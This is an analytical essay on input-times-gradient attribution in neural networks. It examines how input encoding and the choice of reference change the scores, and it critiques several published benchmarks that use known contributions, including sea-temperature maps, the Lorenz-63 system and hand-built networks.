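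The gradient also stays the same, because a small increase in u_i has the same effect as an equal increase in x_i. But the product becomes

(x_i + m_i) · ∂f/∂x_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + m_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

When an encoding shifts the inputs, each score changes by the shift times the sensitivity. If every input gets the same very large shift, this change dominates the score, and the products rank the inputs almost as the gradient does. The choice of encoding can therefore defeat most of the purpose of the multiplication.

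The shift also affects completeness. In a ReLU network, it moves m·∇f between the sum of the products and the constant from the biases. A bias-free network generally needs first-layer biases to produce the same outputs after the shift, so its products add up to the output only in the original encoding.

Suppose a model of electricity demand is linear in temperature, and demand rises by 0.2 gigawatts per degree Celsius. The temperature is 300 kelvin.

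| Temperature recorded in | Value | Slope | Product | Zero on this scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelvin | 300 | 0.2 | 60 | Absolute zero |
| Degrees Fahrenheit | 80.33 | 0.111 | 8.9 | −17.8 °C |
| Degrees Celsius | 26.85 | 0.2 | 5.4 | Freezing point of water |
| Departure from a mean of 288 kelvin | 12 | 0.2 | 2.4 | The mean |

All four products are correct. Each is the amount by which the model's demand at 300 kelvin exceeds its demand at that scale's zero. Fahrenheit's smaller degree doesn't affect the product, so the products differ only because the scales put zero at different temperatures. The choice of zero can also change how the inputs rank. If another input has a product of 10, temperature ranks above it in kelvin and below it on the other three scales. The kelvin product of 60 describes the model correctly but is of little use, because no city will ever be at absolute zero.

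### The experiment on shifted digits

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues applied such a shift to MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on pixels coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and it reached 98.3% accuracy. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0, and made a second network by adjusting the first-layer biases to compensate. The two networks had identical weights and gave identical outputs for corresponding images, so any difference between their heatmaps had to come from the attribution method.

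| Method | Reference | Same heatmap from both networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation and PatternNet, which look for patterns that activate the units | None | Yes |
| Input times gradient | Zero | No |
| Integrated gradients | An image of zeros | No |
| Integrated gradients | An image filled with the data's lowest pixel value | Yes |
| Deep Taylor decomposition with the basic LRP rule | Zero | No |
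| PatternAttribution | Estimated from the training data's covariances | Yes |

SmoothGrad, which averages a method's scores over noisy copies of the picture, gave the same verdict as whichever method it averaged.

Input times gradient gives a score of zero to any pixel whose value is 0, whatever the gradient is. In the first encoding, the black background is 0, so the map must leave it out. In the second, the white strokes of the digit are 0, so only the background and the grey edges can get nonzero scores. Kindermans and colleagues compared heatmaps by eye and did not measure the differences, but this result follows from the multiplication itself, so more heatmaps would add little evidence for it.

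They went on to choose a shift that would produce a particular explanation. If ŝ is the heatmap one wants for a picture x, then a shift of

m_i = ŝ_i / (∂f/∂x_i) − x_i

makes the product equal ŝ_i exactly. For ŝ they used a hand-drawn cat. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3, because otherwise the map would have shown nothing but the cat. Input times gradient, integrated gradients with either reference, and the LRP version of deep Taylor decomposition all produced a visible cat as the explanation of a digit. PatternAttribution did not. Anyone looking at the map would notice a cat, as Kindermans and colleagues point out, but a comparable manipulation of an audio or language model could easily pass unnoticed.

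They concluded that a reliable method must satisfy *input invariance*: its scores should respond to a transformation of the input in the same way the model does. Input times gradient fails this requirement, but it is less clear whether that makes its scores wrong.

### A contribution is relative to a reference

The two rows for integrated gradients suggest that the problem was the choice of reference. An image of zeros is black in the first code and white in the second, so with zero as the reference in both, one heatmap compares the digit with a black image and the other with a white one. When the reference is instead the lowest pixel value, which stands for black in both codes, the heatmaps agree.

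The cat does not contradict this, because after an uneven shift the original black picture has a faint cat on it and no longer corresponds to a uniform image at the lowest pixel value. Adding the same shift to the reference and the input leaves the difference x − x′ unchanged. Every point on the path between them then corresponds to a point on the old path, so integrated gradients cannot change.

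A version of this requirement in which the reference moves with the data is older than the digit experiment. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) calls it *affine scale invariance*, meaning that the scores should stay the same if someone changes a variable's units or zero point and adjusts the function to match. The paper defends this by arguing that many variables have no natural units or zero point. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives the example of a model that uses temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit should lead to the same attribution. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) uses the same two scales and states explicitly that the input and the baseline must represent the same absolute temperatures before and after the conversion.

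*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) demonstrates the property using house prices in New Taipei City. Its model, a Gaussian process (a method of fitting smooth functions to data), predicted the value of a house outside the training set, with the average house as the reference. Integrated gradients were identical for the raw and normalised inputs. Input times gradient satisfies only the part of this axiom that concerns units, because it has no separate reference that can shift with the data.

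Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, argue that attribution depends on a reference point whatever method is used. Even for a linear model with no constant term, they note, w_i x_i is the correct contribution only relative to a reference of zero. Relative to a reference x′, the contribution is w_i (x_i − x′_i), so each reference has its own correct answer.

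They illustrate this with a small network that takes a map of one year's surface temperatures from a climate simulation and estimates the global mean temperature averaged over 80 simulations. Averaging removes natural fluctuations such as El Niño, so the network has to pick out the warming signal from a single noisy map. For one simulation's 2022 map, the network estimated 15.4 °C. They then explained this estimate relative to four different references.

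| Reference map | Output for it (°C) | Total to divide (°C) | Regions that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0 | 15.4 | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 | 1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 | −0.3 | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

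The first row concerns why the planet is not at 0 °C, and the second why 2022 was warmer than the late nineteenth century. The Himalayas matter a good deal to the second question but not much to the first. For each reference, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, an approximation to Shapley values, gave almost identical maps, which Mamalakis and colleagues attribute to the simple network and the nearly linear task. If they are right, the gradient barely changes between references, and most of the variation from row to row comes from x − x′. But the scores do not depend only on distance from the reference. The high latitudes warmed strongly after 1850–1880 and still scored close to zero, perhaps because their temperatures vary so much from year to year that the network learned to give them little weight.

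Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), from the same group, come closest to answering Kindermans and colleagues directly. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, they repeated the shift on images of artificial shapes and again found that the product changed. They call a method "ignorant to zero input" if it must give a score of zero to any input of zero, and count this as a weakness. But they add that the results may be more informative if read as explanations relative to a blank image.

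I think this interpretation rebuts the objection that the scores are wrong, since correct answers to different questions can differ. But it doesn't justify input times gradient as a method, because whoever encoded the data chose the reference, probably for reasons unrelated to explanation, and a user who simply multiplies inputs by gradients may never find out what it was.

The repair is to choose a reference x′ openly and use

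(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i.

When the gradient is multiplied by x − x′, shifting the zero point of the input scale moves x and x′ together and leaves the score unchanged. The sum of the scores over all inputs approximates f(x) − f(x′), and plain input times gradient is the case x′ = 0. The approximation tends to be better when x′ is close to x, because the tangent line has less distance over which to diverge from the curve. For x² at x = 3, the estimate relative to 0 is 18, twice the true difference of 9. Relative to 2, the estimate is 6 and the true difference is 5.

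### Splitting a value and splitting a difference

Mamalakis and colleagues distinguish sensitivity from attribution using the function F = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point (0, 0), where the output is 1. The gradient there is (cos 0, −sin 0) = (1, 0), so the output is sensitive to X₁ but not to X₂. However, they attribute the whole output to X₂, because sin 0 = 0 and cos 0 = 1.

Input times gradient agrees with neither, because both inputs are zero and so both products are zero. This looks like a failure, and they describe a similar case as one. In a sum of cosines with every input at zero, each term adds 1 to the output, so they think a method that returns only zeros gives a distorted picture.

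Zero is the correct attribution relative to the all-zero input, though. The input is the same as the reference, so F(x) − F(x′) = 0 and there is no difference to divide. Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values from a zero reference also return zero for both inputs. Mamalakis and colleagues were dividing the output's value, which is a different task.

Dividing the value of F among its inputs is ambiguous, because the function doesn't determine which term a constant belongs to. For example, F = sin X₁ + cos X₂ can also be written as (sin X₁ + 1) + (cos X₂ − 1). At (0, 0), the original terms are 0 and 1, but the rewritten terms are 1 and 0, so the credit moves from X₂ to X₁ even though the function is the same. Dividing the difference F(x) − F(x′), where x′ is the reference point, avoids this. If F is a sum of separate terms C_i(X_i), input *i* contributes C_i(x_i) − C_i(x′_i), and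 any constant added to C_i cancels.

Their paper states that C_i(x_i) is by definition the contribution relative to a zero baseline. That holds only if C_i(0) = 0, as it does for the sine but not for the cosine, since cos(0) = 1.

Choosing a reference where the output is zero recovers their answer as a difference, but there is more than one such point.

| Score at (0, 0) | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
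| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Value of each term | 0 | 1 |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Difference from (0, π/2), where F = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference from (−π/2, 0), where F = 0 | 1 | 0 |

The references in the last two rows both have an output of zero, but they lead to opposite answers. An analyst who wants to explain "the output itself" by choosing a zero-output reference therefore still has to specify which reference.

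A well-chosen reference does not make the gradient at one point sufficient, because subtracting x′ accounts for the reference but not for the function's curvature. With (0, π/2) as the reference, the score for X₂ should be 1, but (x₂ − x′₂) · ∂F/∂X₂ is −π/2 × 0 = 0, because the cosine is flat at its peak. Integrated gradients would return 1.

### Choosing a reference

Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a reference by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the cause had been absent. They recommend a reference whose score is near zero, so that one can read the contributions as shares of the output itself. The reference should also contain no signal, because a near-zero score isn't enough. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero, and contributions measured against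 that picture would include traces of the microscope and of the alteration.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a black image as the baseline for photographs, though it notes that an image of random noise would also contain no objects. With a black baseline, every method that multiplies by the input minus the baseline (x − x′) gives a black pixel a score of zero, even if the pixel belongs to a black cat that the network recognised by its colour.

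Mamalakis and colleagues think the choice of reference is less open for classifiers than for models that predict a quantity. They argue that the classes already provide the comparison, so a single uninformative reference should be enough. The digit experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because integrated gradients produced different heatmaps with an all-black reference and an all-white one, though neither picture contains a digit.

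Analysts usually standardise numerical inputs by subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so zero, the reference point, represents the average value. Input times gradient then estimates how far each input's departure from average has moved the prediction. This comparison is often sensible, but it depends on the data used to calculate the mean. An analyst who standardised the climate maps using data from 1850–1880 would get different products from one who used 2070–2100, even if both adjusted the network to make identical predictions.

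The average may also be a state that never occurs. If a column records whether a house has a garage as 0 or 1, its mean might be 0.6, a value that no house can have. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, raise the same issue for the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos made up of three equations derived from a model of convection. In the raw coordinates, the all-zero state is an unstable equilibrium that the chaotic motion never reaches, so the product measures departures from a state outside the system's normal behaviour. Standardising moves the reference to the mean, which Higgs and colleagues warn may not be a realisable state either.

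For this system, one can show that it is not. The equations are

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The equations keep the same form if x and y both change sign, so x and y each average zero over a long run. If x and y are ever both exactly zero, the first two equations keep them there and the third makes z decay to zero. The chaotic motion never settles this way, so it never passes through its own mean.

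The effect of an impossible reference depends on the method. Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values run the model on the reference or on mixtures of it with the real input, and a model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data may be arbitrary. Higgs and colleagues point out that the straight path from the reference to the input can cross unphysical states even when both ends are realistic. Input times gradient avoids this problem because it evaluates the model only at the real input. But it extends the slope there all the way to the reference, so it may estimate the model's behaviour at a point where neither the slope nor the model's output is meaningful.

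Higgs and colleagues advise choosing the reference to suit the scientific question and reporting it with every attribution. Suitable choices in their field include a climatological mean that varies with the day of the year, a reference forecast, and another forecast from the same set.

### One-hot inputs

The all-zero reference can never occur in DNA. A network that reads DNA usually receives four numbers for each position, one each for the bases A, C, G and T. The number for the base that is present is 1 and the other three are 0, which is called *one-hot encoding*. Multiplying by the input therefore keeps the gradient at the observed base and discards the other three. With zero as the reference, the score estimates the effect of replacing the base with no base at all, but every training sequence has exactly one base in each position.

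Molecules raise the same difficulty. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a chemistry network that receives each atom's type in one-hot form by using a reference with all the atom and bond features set to zero. In one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the predicted score and all other pairs for −3%. Those percentages are relative to a molecule whose atoms have no type. (The same paper accepts an all-zero vector as the reference for text, although it corresponds to no word.)

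The gradient at the observed base also has an arbitrary part. Let x_A, x_C, x_G and x_T be the four numbers at one position. They always add up to 1, so one could add

k · (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

to the model for any number k without changing its output on a single real sequence. All four gradients at that position would nevertheless rise by k, and so would the product. The accuracy of predictions on real sequences cannot determine k, just as the class probabilities could not determine a function added to every class score. Integrated gradients from zero has the same weakness, because the added term changes the output for the all-zero input.

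The differences between the four gradients do not depend on k. Subtracting their mean from each removes the arbitrary part. Here are two invented positions, both with base A in the sequence.

| Position | Gradients for A, C, G, T | Input times gradient | Gradient for A minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Second | 0.5, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

By input times gradient, the first position matters four times as much as the second. But according to the gradients, replacing the A at the first position would change the output by at most 0.1, while replacing the base at the second would lower it by 0.6 to 1.0.

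The correction amounts to choosing a different reference. If x′ is ¼ for each base, the four scores (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i at a position add up to the gradient for the observed base minus the mean of the four gradients. No real sequence contains a quarter of each base at one position, but the four values add up to 1, so the arbitrary term is zero at both the reference and the input. The term is also zero if the reference is a real base. The gradient for A minus the gradient for G estimates how much the output would fall if a mutation replaced A with G, and running the network on the mutated sequence checks that estimate.

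## Tests on numerical data with known contributions

Several research groups have built numerical tests with known contributions by writing a formula, generating random inputs and computing the outputs. If the formula is simple enough, nobody can dispute how much each input added. But attribution methods explain networks, so the experimenters must still train a network on the data, and the network may not have learned the formula.

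### Sea temperatures and an additive function

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, modelled their test on a common task in climate science, predicting a region's climate from a map of sea surface temperatures. They generated a million artificial maps of 458 points each. The value at each point represents the departure from the average temperature for the month. These values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 at every point, and the correlations between points match those in real monthly observations.

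The output is a sum of separate functions, one for each point:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈).

Each C_i is a line with five bends, one of them at zero, and six randomly chosen slopes. The slopes are similar for nearby points. Because C_i(0) = 0, the contribution of point *i*, relative to a map with normal temperatures everywhere, is C_i(x_i). Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values would all give this answer for F.

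The network had six hidden layers of ReLU units and was trained on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, it explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the output. A linear regression explained 65%, so the function is far from linear. For each test map, Mamalakis and colleagues calculated the correlation between a method's 458 scores and the 458 true contributions.

| Score | Average correlation with the true contributions |
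|---|---|
| Gradient | Near 0 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies of the map | Near 0 |
| Input times gradient | About 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | About 0.8 |
| Occlusion, one point at a time | About 0.8 |
| LRP-z | About 0.8 |
| Input times gradient, on the linear regression | About 0.55 |

The row for LRP-z adds no independent evidence, because it equals input times gradient in a ReLU network.

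On one of the maps that Mamalakis and colleagues show, the gradient's correlation was −0.08. The gradient was negative over the eastern tropical and southern Pacific, which had raised the output, and positive over the tropical Atlantic, which had lowered it. Input times gradient and the other methods with correlations near 0.8 gave both regions the correct sign, but another version of LRP did not. That version passes back only positive contributions within the network and gives every score the same sign as the prediction, so it marked the whole Atlantic as having raised the output. Its correlation on this map was only 0.58 even against the absolute values of the true contributions.

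### Why the gradient scored zero

If each C_i is a straight line with slope s, the contribution is s times x. When s is positive, a warm point raises the output and a cold point lowers it. In these data a point is cold as often as it is warm, so the sign of the slope does not predict the sign of the contribution.

To get the correlation, let s and x be independent and let both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of the slope and the contribution is

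Cov(s, sx) = E[s²x] − E[s]·E[sx] = E[s²]·E[x] = 1 × 0 = 0.

The correlation is therefore also zero. The bends in the real C_i don't change this on average, because the random slopes have no bias toward warm or cold.

Many saliency maps display only the size of the gradient, and for sizes the result is different. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √q, where q = 2/π ≈ 0.637. Then

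Cov(|s|, |sx|) = E[s²]·E|x| − E|s|·E|s|·E|x| = √q · (1 − q),

Var|s| = 1 − q, and Var|sx| = 1 − q².

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

√q · (1 − q) / √((1 − q)(1 − q²)) = √(q / (1 + q)) = √(2 / (π + 2)) ≈ 0.62.

The gradient could therefore get a respectable score on the same kind of data in a benchmark that ignored signs. That score would mean little, because the absolute value of the input, which contains no information about the model, also has a correlation of 0.62 with the size of the contribution. The two correlations are equal because the calculation is symmetric in s and x.

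The zero correlation also depends on how the inputs are centred. If x has mean μ and variance 1, the signed correlation between slope and contribution is μ/√(1 + μ²), which is 0.95 when μ = 3. But analysts usually standardise their inputs, so μ is usually 0.

Mamalakis and colleagues say that the gradient may still be a good estimate of sensitivity, which their benchmark doesn't test. They show that a correct sensitivity can be useless as an estimate of contribution, even when the network predicts almost perfectly.

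### What a correlation of 0.8 measures

Input times gradient did as well on this benchmark as methods that need far more computation. But correlation measures only the pattern of scores across the map, not their scale or total. If every C_i were x_i², the products would be twice the true contributions at every point, and the correlation would still be 1.

No method scored higher than about 0.8, which is also odd, because integrated gradients and occlusion, both with a baseline of zero, are exact for additive functions and would have scored 1 on F itself. The shortfall must come from the network, which inevitably differs from F. Mamalakis and colleagues say in advance that this difference makes a perfect score impossible, and they generated a million maps to keep it small.

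A network can differ a good deal from F and still explain 99% of the variance, because the inputs are correlated. Take two inputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.995, and let the true output be x₁. A network that ignores x₁ and returns x₂ has a mean squared error of

E[(x₁ − x₂)²] = 2 × (1 − 0.995) = 0.01,

so its R² is 0.99. The formula gives all the credit to x₁. A correct explanation of the network gives all of it to x₂, and the benchmark would mark that explanation as completely wrong. Neighbouring patches of sea are correlated in just this way, although usually less strongly.

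In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) created conditions in which an accurate network may not have learned the formula. They generated datasets with increasingly strong correlations between the inputs and trained several networks on each. The attributions could vary far more from one network to another when the correlations were strong. Krell and colleagues conclude that this increase arose because the networks learned very different ways to solve the same problem, not because the methods became less faithful to the networks.

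They also found that attributions varied much less when they scored groups of neighbouring grid cells instead of single cells. The two-input example suggests why. Attributions from a network that uses x₁ and a network that uses x₂ differ for each input but nearly match for the pair. Krell and colleagues suggest that someone with real data, where the true contributions are unknown, can train several networks and treat differences among their attributions as a warning that correlated inputs are affecting them.

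Another complication with the 0.8 is that input times gradient, unlike integrated gradients, is not exact on F. If C_i rises with slope 1 until x_i = 1 and then falls with slope −1, the contribution at x_i = 1.5 is 0.5, but the product is −1.5. The effect of such bends can be estimated by numerical integration. For points built by the published recipe, with four random bends besides the one at zero and an independent slope on each segment, the correlation between x times the true slope and the true contribution is about 0.72.

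The network's products therefore seem to have matched the truth better than products computed from the true slopes would have, though the comparison is rough because 0.72 pools all points while the published figure averages over maps. This is likely because the network smoothed out the bends in F. Its slope at the current value would then be closer to its average slope between zero and that value, which would also explain why input times gradient and integrated gradients did equally well. If so, the benchmark was an easy test of input times gradient, because the network's function was less curved than F.

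F also has no interactions between inputs. Mamalakis and colleagues chose an additive function because its contributions are beyond dispute, and they acknowledge that some physical problems don't have this form. With a function such as x₁x₂, the products of input and gradient can double-count the output, which this test could not have revealed.

### A chaotic system with known equations

The Lorenz-63 equations do contain interactions, since they multiply x by y and x by z. In a preprint, Higgs and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to predict the system's state 0.25 time units ahead from its current state. The network's R² on held-out data was 0.9999. It has three inputs and three outputs, so each attribution method produces nine scores for every state.

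Because the equations are known, so are the true derivatives of the forecast. A tiny disturbance δ to the state grows or shrinks according to dδ/dt = Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the three equations:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dx/dt** | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| **dy/dt** | 28 − z | −1 | −x |
| **dz/dt** | y | x | −8/3 |

Solving this equation along the trajectory for 0.25 time units gives a table T with nine entries, where T_oi is the true sensitivity of output *o* to input *i*. Meteorologists call this calculation the tangent-linear model and have long used it to see where forecast errors come from.

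Higgs and colleagues derived three sets of reference scores from T, each by replacing the network's gradient in an attribution method's formula with the true derivative.

| Reference | Formula | Methods it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent-linear | T_oi | Gradient |
| State-weighted | x_i · T_oi | Input times gradient, LRP |
| Path-integrated | (x_i − x′_i) · average of T_oi on the line from x′ to x | Integrated gradients, Shapley values |

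Seven methods were compared with all three references at 500 states. Each group of methods agreed best with its own reference. With a matching reference, the signs agreed in 90% to 100% of cases and the correlation between absolute values was 0.86 to 0.99, leaving out the version of LRP that discards negative contributions. With a reference from another group, the signs agreed in 65% to 76% of cases and the correlation between absolute values was 0.19 to 0.33.

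Signs also mattered here. Correlations between the gradient's group and the group that includes input times gradient ranged from −0.08 to 0.02 with signs and reached 0.35 without them. That is lower than 0.62, but the Lorenz variables and their slopes are neither independent nor normally distributed.

Higgs and colleagues explain the fairly high sign agreement between groups by saying that the equations fix the sign of each derivative. This is doubtful because several entries of J contain x, y or z and change sign as the system moves. Even where a derivative's sign is fixed, multiplying by a negative input reverses the sign of the score. Random guessing would get half the signs right, so 65% is not far above chance.

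The high matched scores do not show that input times gradient measures contributions, because the method multiplies x_i by the network's derivative and its reference multiplies x_i by the true derivative. The two agree whenever the network has learned the right derivative, whether or not the product is a contribution. For x², an accurate network would give 2x², which matches the reference exactly but is twice the contribution. Higgs and colleagues describe each reference as a ground truth only for the methods it was built to match.

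The path-integrated reference is more informative about contributions, because its scores add up to the true difference between the forecasts from x and x′. Input times gradient and integrated gradients fell into separate groups, which Higgs and colleagues interpret as the two methods measuring different things. But the network was trained on standardised inputs, where zero is the mean state, and integrated gradients started from the mean state. If the researchers also multiplied the gradients by the standardised inputs, both methods had the same reference point, and the split must come from the curvature and interactions that a single gradient misses.

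### Accurate forecasts with inaccurate gradients

The Lorenz system moves around two lobes and occasionally crosses from one to the other. The network forecasts well in the lobes, where small errors grow slowly, and less well in the corridor between them, where small errors can grow fast. Higgs and colleagues found that the attributions were nevertheless better in the corridor.

Each state has a ratio between the strongest and weakest stretching that T applies to a small disturbance, and this ratio is high in the corridor. For six of the seven methods, the mismatch between the explanations and their reference fell as the ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The forecast error rose weakly with the ratio (0.23), so these explanations tended to agree less with the physics where the forecasts were more accurate.

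Their interpretation is that errors barely grow in a stable region, so a network can have the wrong derivatives there and still predict nearly the right state, whereas in the corridor it needs roughly correct derivatives to forecast well. This is plausible, partly because a close match in outputs never guarantees a close match in slopes. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 1.

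Part of the pattern may come from the measure of agreement, the cosine of the angle between the two sets of nine scores. When one direction of stretching dominates T, a network that gets this direction right has a cosine close to 1, even if everything else is wrong. In the lobes, where no direction dominates as strongly, a network has to get more of the table right to reach the same cosine.

Either way, the mismatch in the lobes comes mostly from the network. For the gradient and for input times gradient, the method and the reference use the same formula, so any disagreement must come from derivatives that the network learned incorrectly. This happened at an R² of 0.9999, far above the 0.99 on which the sea-temperature benchmark relies.

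### Classification with irrelevant inputs

Input times gradient did much worse in *AGOP-IxG*, a preprint by Katakam (2026). He built three classification tasks, each with 20 inputs, three classes and 5,000 examples. Only the first five or six inputs enter the formulas for the class scores, and the rest are noise. The label is the class with the highest score after a small random disturbance.

| Task | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Score of class 3 |
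|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted sum of x₀ to x₄ | Same inputs, other weights | Same inputs, other weights |
| Sparse nonlinear | sin(x₀) + x₁² | x₂x₃ + x₄ | cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃² |
| Interaction | x₀x₁ + x₂ | x₃x₄ + x₅ | x₀x₃ + x₁x₄ |

For every correctly classified test example, Katakam compared the absolute scores for the predicted class with the true ones. The table gives the rank correlation, followed by the share of the total score assigned to the noise inputs. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs around one example, and AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own proposal. All figures are averages over four repetitions.

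| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.521, 30% | 0.400, 46% | 0.431, 54% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559, 25% | 0.403, 45% | 0.432, 53% |
| SHAP | 0.642, 16% | 0.511, 41% | 0.466, 50% |
| LIME | 0.696, 17% | 0.358, 62% | 0.230, 63% |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707, 7% | 0.516, 24% | 0.534, 40% |

On all three tasks, input times gradient had a lower rank correlation than SHAP and lost a larger share of its attribution to noise. It was much faster, taking about 0.01 seconds for the whole test set, compared with 33 seconds for SHAP. The tests did not include the plain gradient, so they can't show whether multiplying by the input helped.

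The result on the linear task is surprising because input times gradient is exact for a linear model, yet it came last. The network therefore cannot have been linear. Katakam reports that it classified 100% of the training examples correctly, even though the random disturbance had given some of them the wrong label. This is better evidence that the network had memorised the wrong labels than for Katakam's interpretation that the remaining test errors were unavoidable. To memorise them, the network had to fit a nonlinear function to individual examples, and it probably used the noise inputs to tell those examples apart.

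If the network really used the noise inputs, a method that gives them part of the credit describes the network correctly. A network can have a good reason to use an input that is unrelated to the target, as with a suppressor variable. The benchmark counts all such credit as error, so it gives better scores to methods that smooth over the network's peculiarities. SHAP does this by comparing each example with 200 others. AGOP-IxG does it by filtering the gradient before multiplying it by the input's distance from its mean. The filter gives more weight to directions in which the gradients were large across the training set, and removes the weakest. On the linear task it kept 2 of 20 directions. The result is closer to the formula, but it might describe less accurately what the network did with a particular example.

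The rank correlations also have a ceiling, which the table does not show. On the linear task, 15 of the 20 true scores are tied at zero, so a method that ranks the five relevant inputs perfectly but gives the noise inputs tiny, unequal scores cannot reach 1. Twenty different ranks have a sum of squared deviations of 665, and tying 15 of them lowers the sum to 385. The highest correlation such a method can reach is √(385/665), or 0.76. Compared with that limit, 0.707 is nearly perfect and 0.521 is better than it looks.

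The true scores for the linear task are also flawed, because Katakam uses only the weights in the predicted class's formula, while the labels depend only on differences between the class scores. An input with the same weight in all three classes would not affect any label, but the benchmark would still list it as a contributor.

For the two nonlinear tasks, he calculated the true scores by multiplying each input by the true gradient, which he estimated by making small changes to the formula's inputs. This is circular in the same way as the state-weighted Lorenz reference. For sin(x₀) + x₁² at x₀ = x₁ = 1, his procedure gives 21% of the credit to x₀ and 79% to x₁. Setting x₀ to zero changes the formula's value by 0.84, and setting x₁ to zero changes it by 1, which would make the shares 46% and 54%.

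The circularity should have helped input times gradient, whose formula defined the right answer, but SHAP came closer. The cause is more likely the network's gradient than the formula. At a single point, that gradient probably approximated the true gradient poorly, and SHAP's averaging over many points probably cancelled some of the error.

### Building the network by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, close the gap between formula and network by setting the weights of small networks by hand, so that each network carries out a known rule exactly. They criticise earlier benchmarks for taking the right answers from the process that generated the data, which an imperfect trained network may not follow. They calculate their own true scores by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, and recording the change in output. For comparison, they also trained ordinary ReLU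 networks on the same data.

The table gives the mean squared error of two methods, so lower is better.

| Rule | Product, built network | Integrated gradients, built network | Product, trained network | Integrated gradients, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| A category switches another input's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.084 |
| One input cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.060 |
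| A value of zero carries meaning | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.345 |
| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Input times gradient was exact for the weighted sum on the built networks, as the theory requires. It was also exact when a category determined the weight of another input, for instance when salary counts differently for old and young borrowers. Once the category is fixed, the output is linear in the other input.

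The rule about zero represents cases such as a heart rate of 0, which is very informative about a patient. Input times gradient must score that reading as zero. Integrated gradients starting from zero would too, so its perfect result implies that Lee and colleagues used a different starting point for this input.

Both gradient methods failed on cancellation. In the built network, an active cancelling input switches off the hidden unit that carries the other input's effect, so the gradient is zero and both methods assign zero to both inputs. Estimated Shapley values had a smaller error, 0.055, because their calculation also includes combinations in which the cancelling input is absent. The gradient methods handled cancellation better in the trained networks. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, which rarely all switch off together.

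On the OR rule, input times gradient had an error of 3.287 for the built network and only 0.066 for the trained one, although both networks predicted the outputs almost perfectly. The data contain only the values +1 and −1, and matching the outputs at those points does not constrain a network's slopes there. The results of a method that uses a single slope therefore depend on how someone built the network or how training happened to set its weights.

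On the trained networks, input times gradient had a larger average error than integrated gradients for all six rules. The margins are uncertain because some results varied widely over the five runs, and because the measured errors include those of the networks as well as those of the methods. In a separate test that does not require known contributions, Lee and colleagues made tiny changes to the inputs of a function whose slope changes abruptly and measured how far the scores moved. On the trained networks, the figure was about 97 for input times gradient, 18 for integrated gradients and 1 for estimated Shapley values. On the hand-built network, it was 1.9 for both input times gradient and integrated gradients. This fits the explanation suggested above for Katakam's results, that training leaves small irregularities in the slope, which averaging removes. Lee and colleagues caution that results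 on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, keep the trained network but redefine the correct scores. They generate tables, time series and black-and-white images from parts that they can remove cleanly, and define a part's true score as the change in the network's output when they remove it. A network that has learned the wrong rule therefore does not invalidate the comparison. However, the nine methods they test all treat the model as a black box, so input times gradient is not among them.

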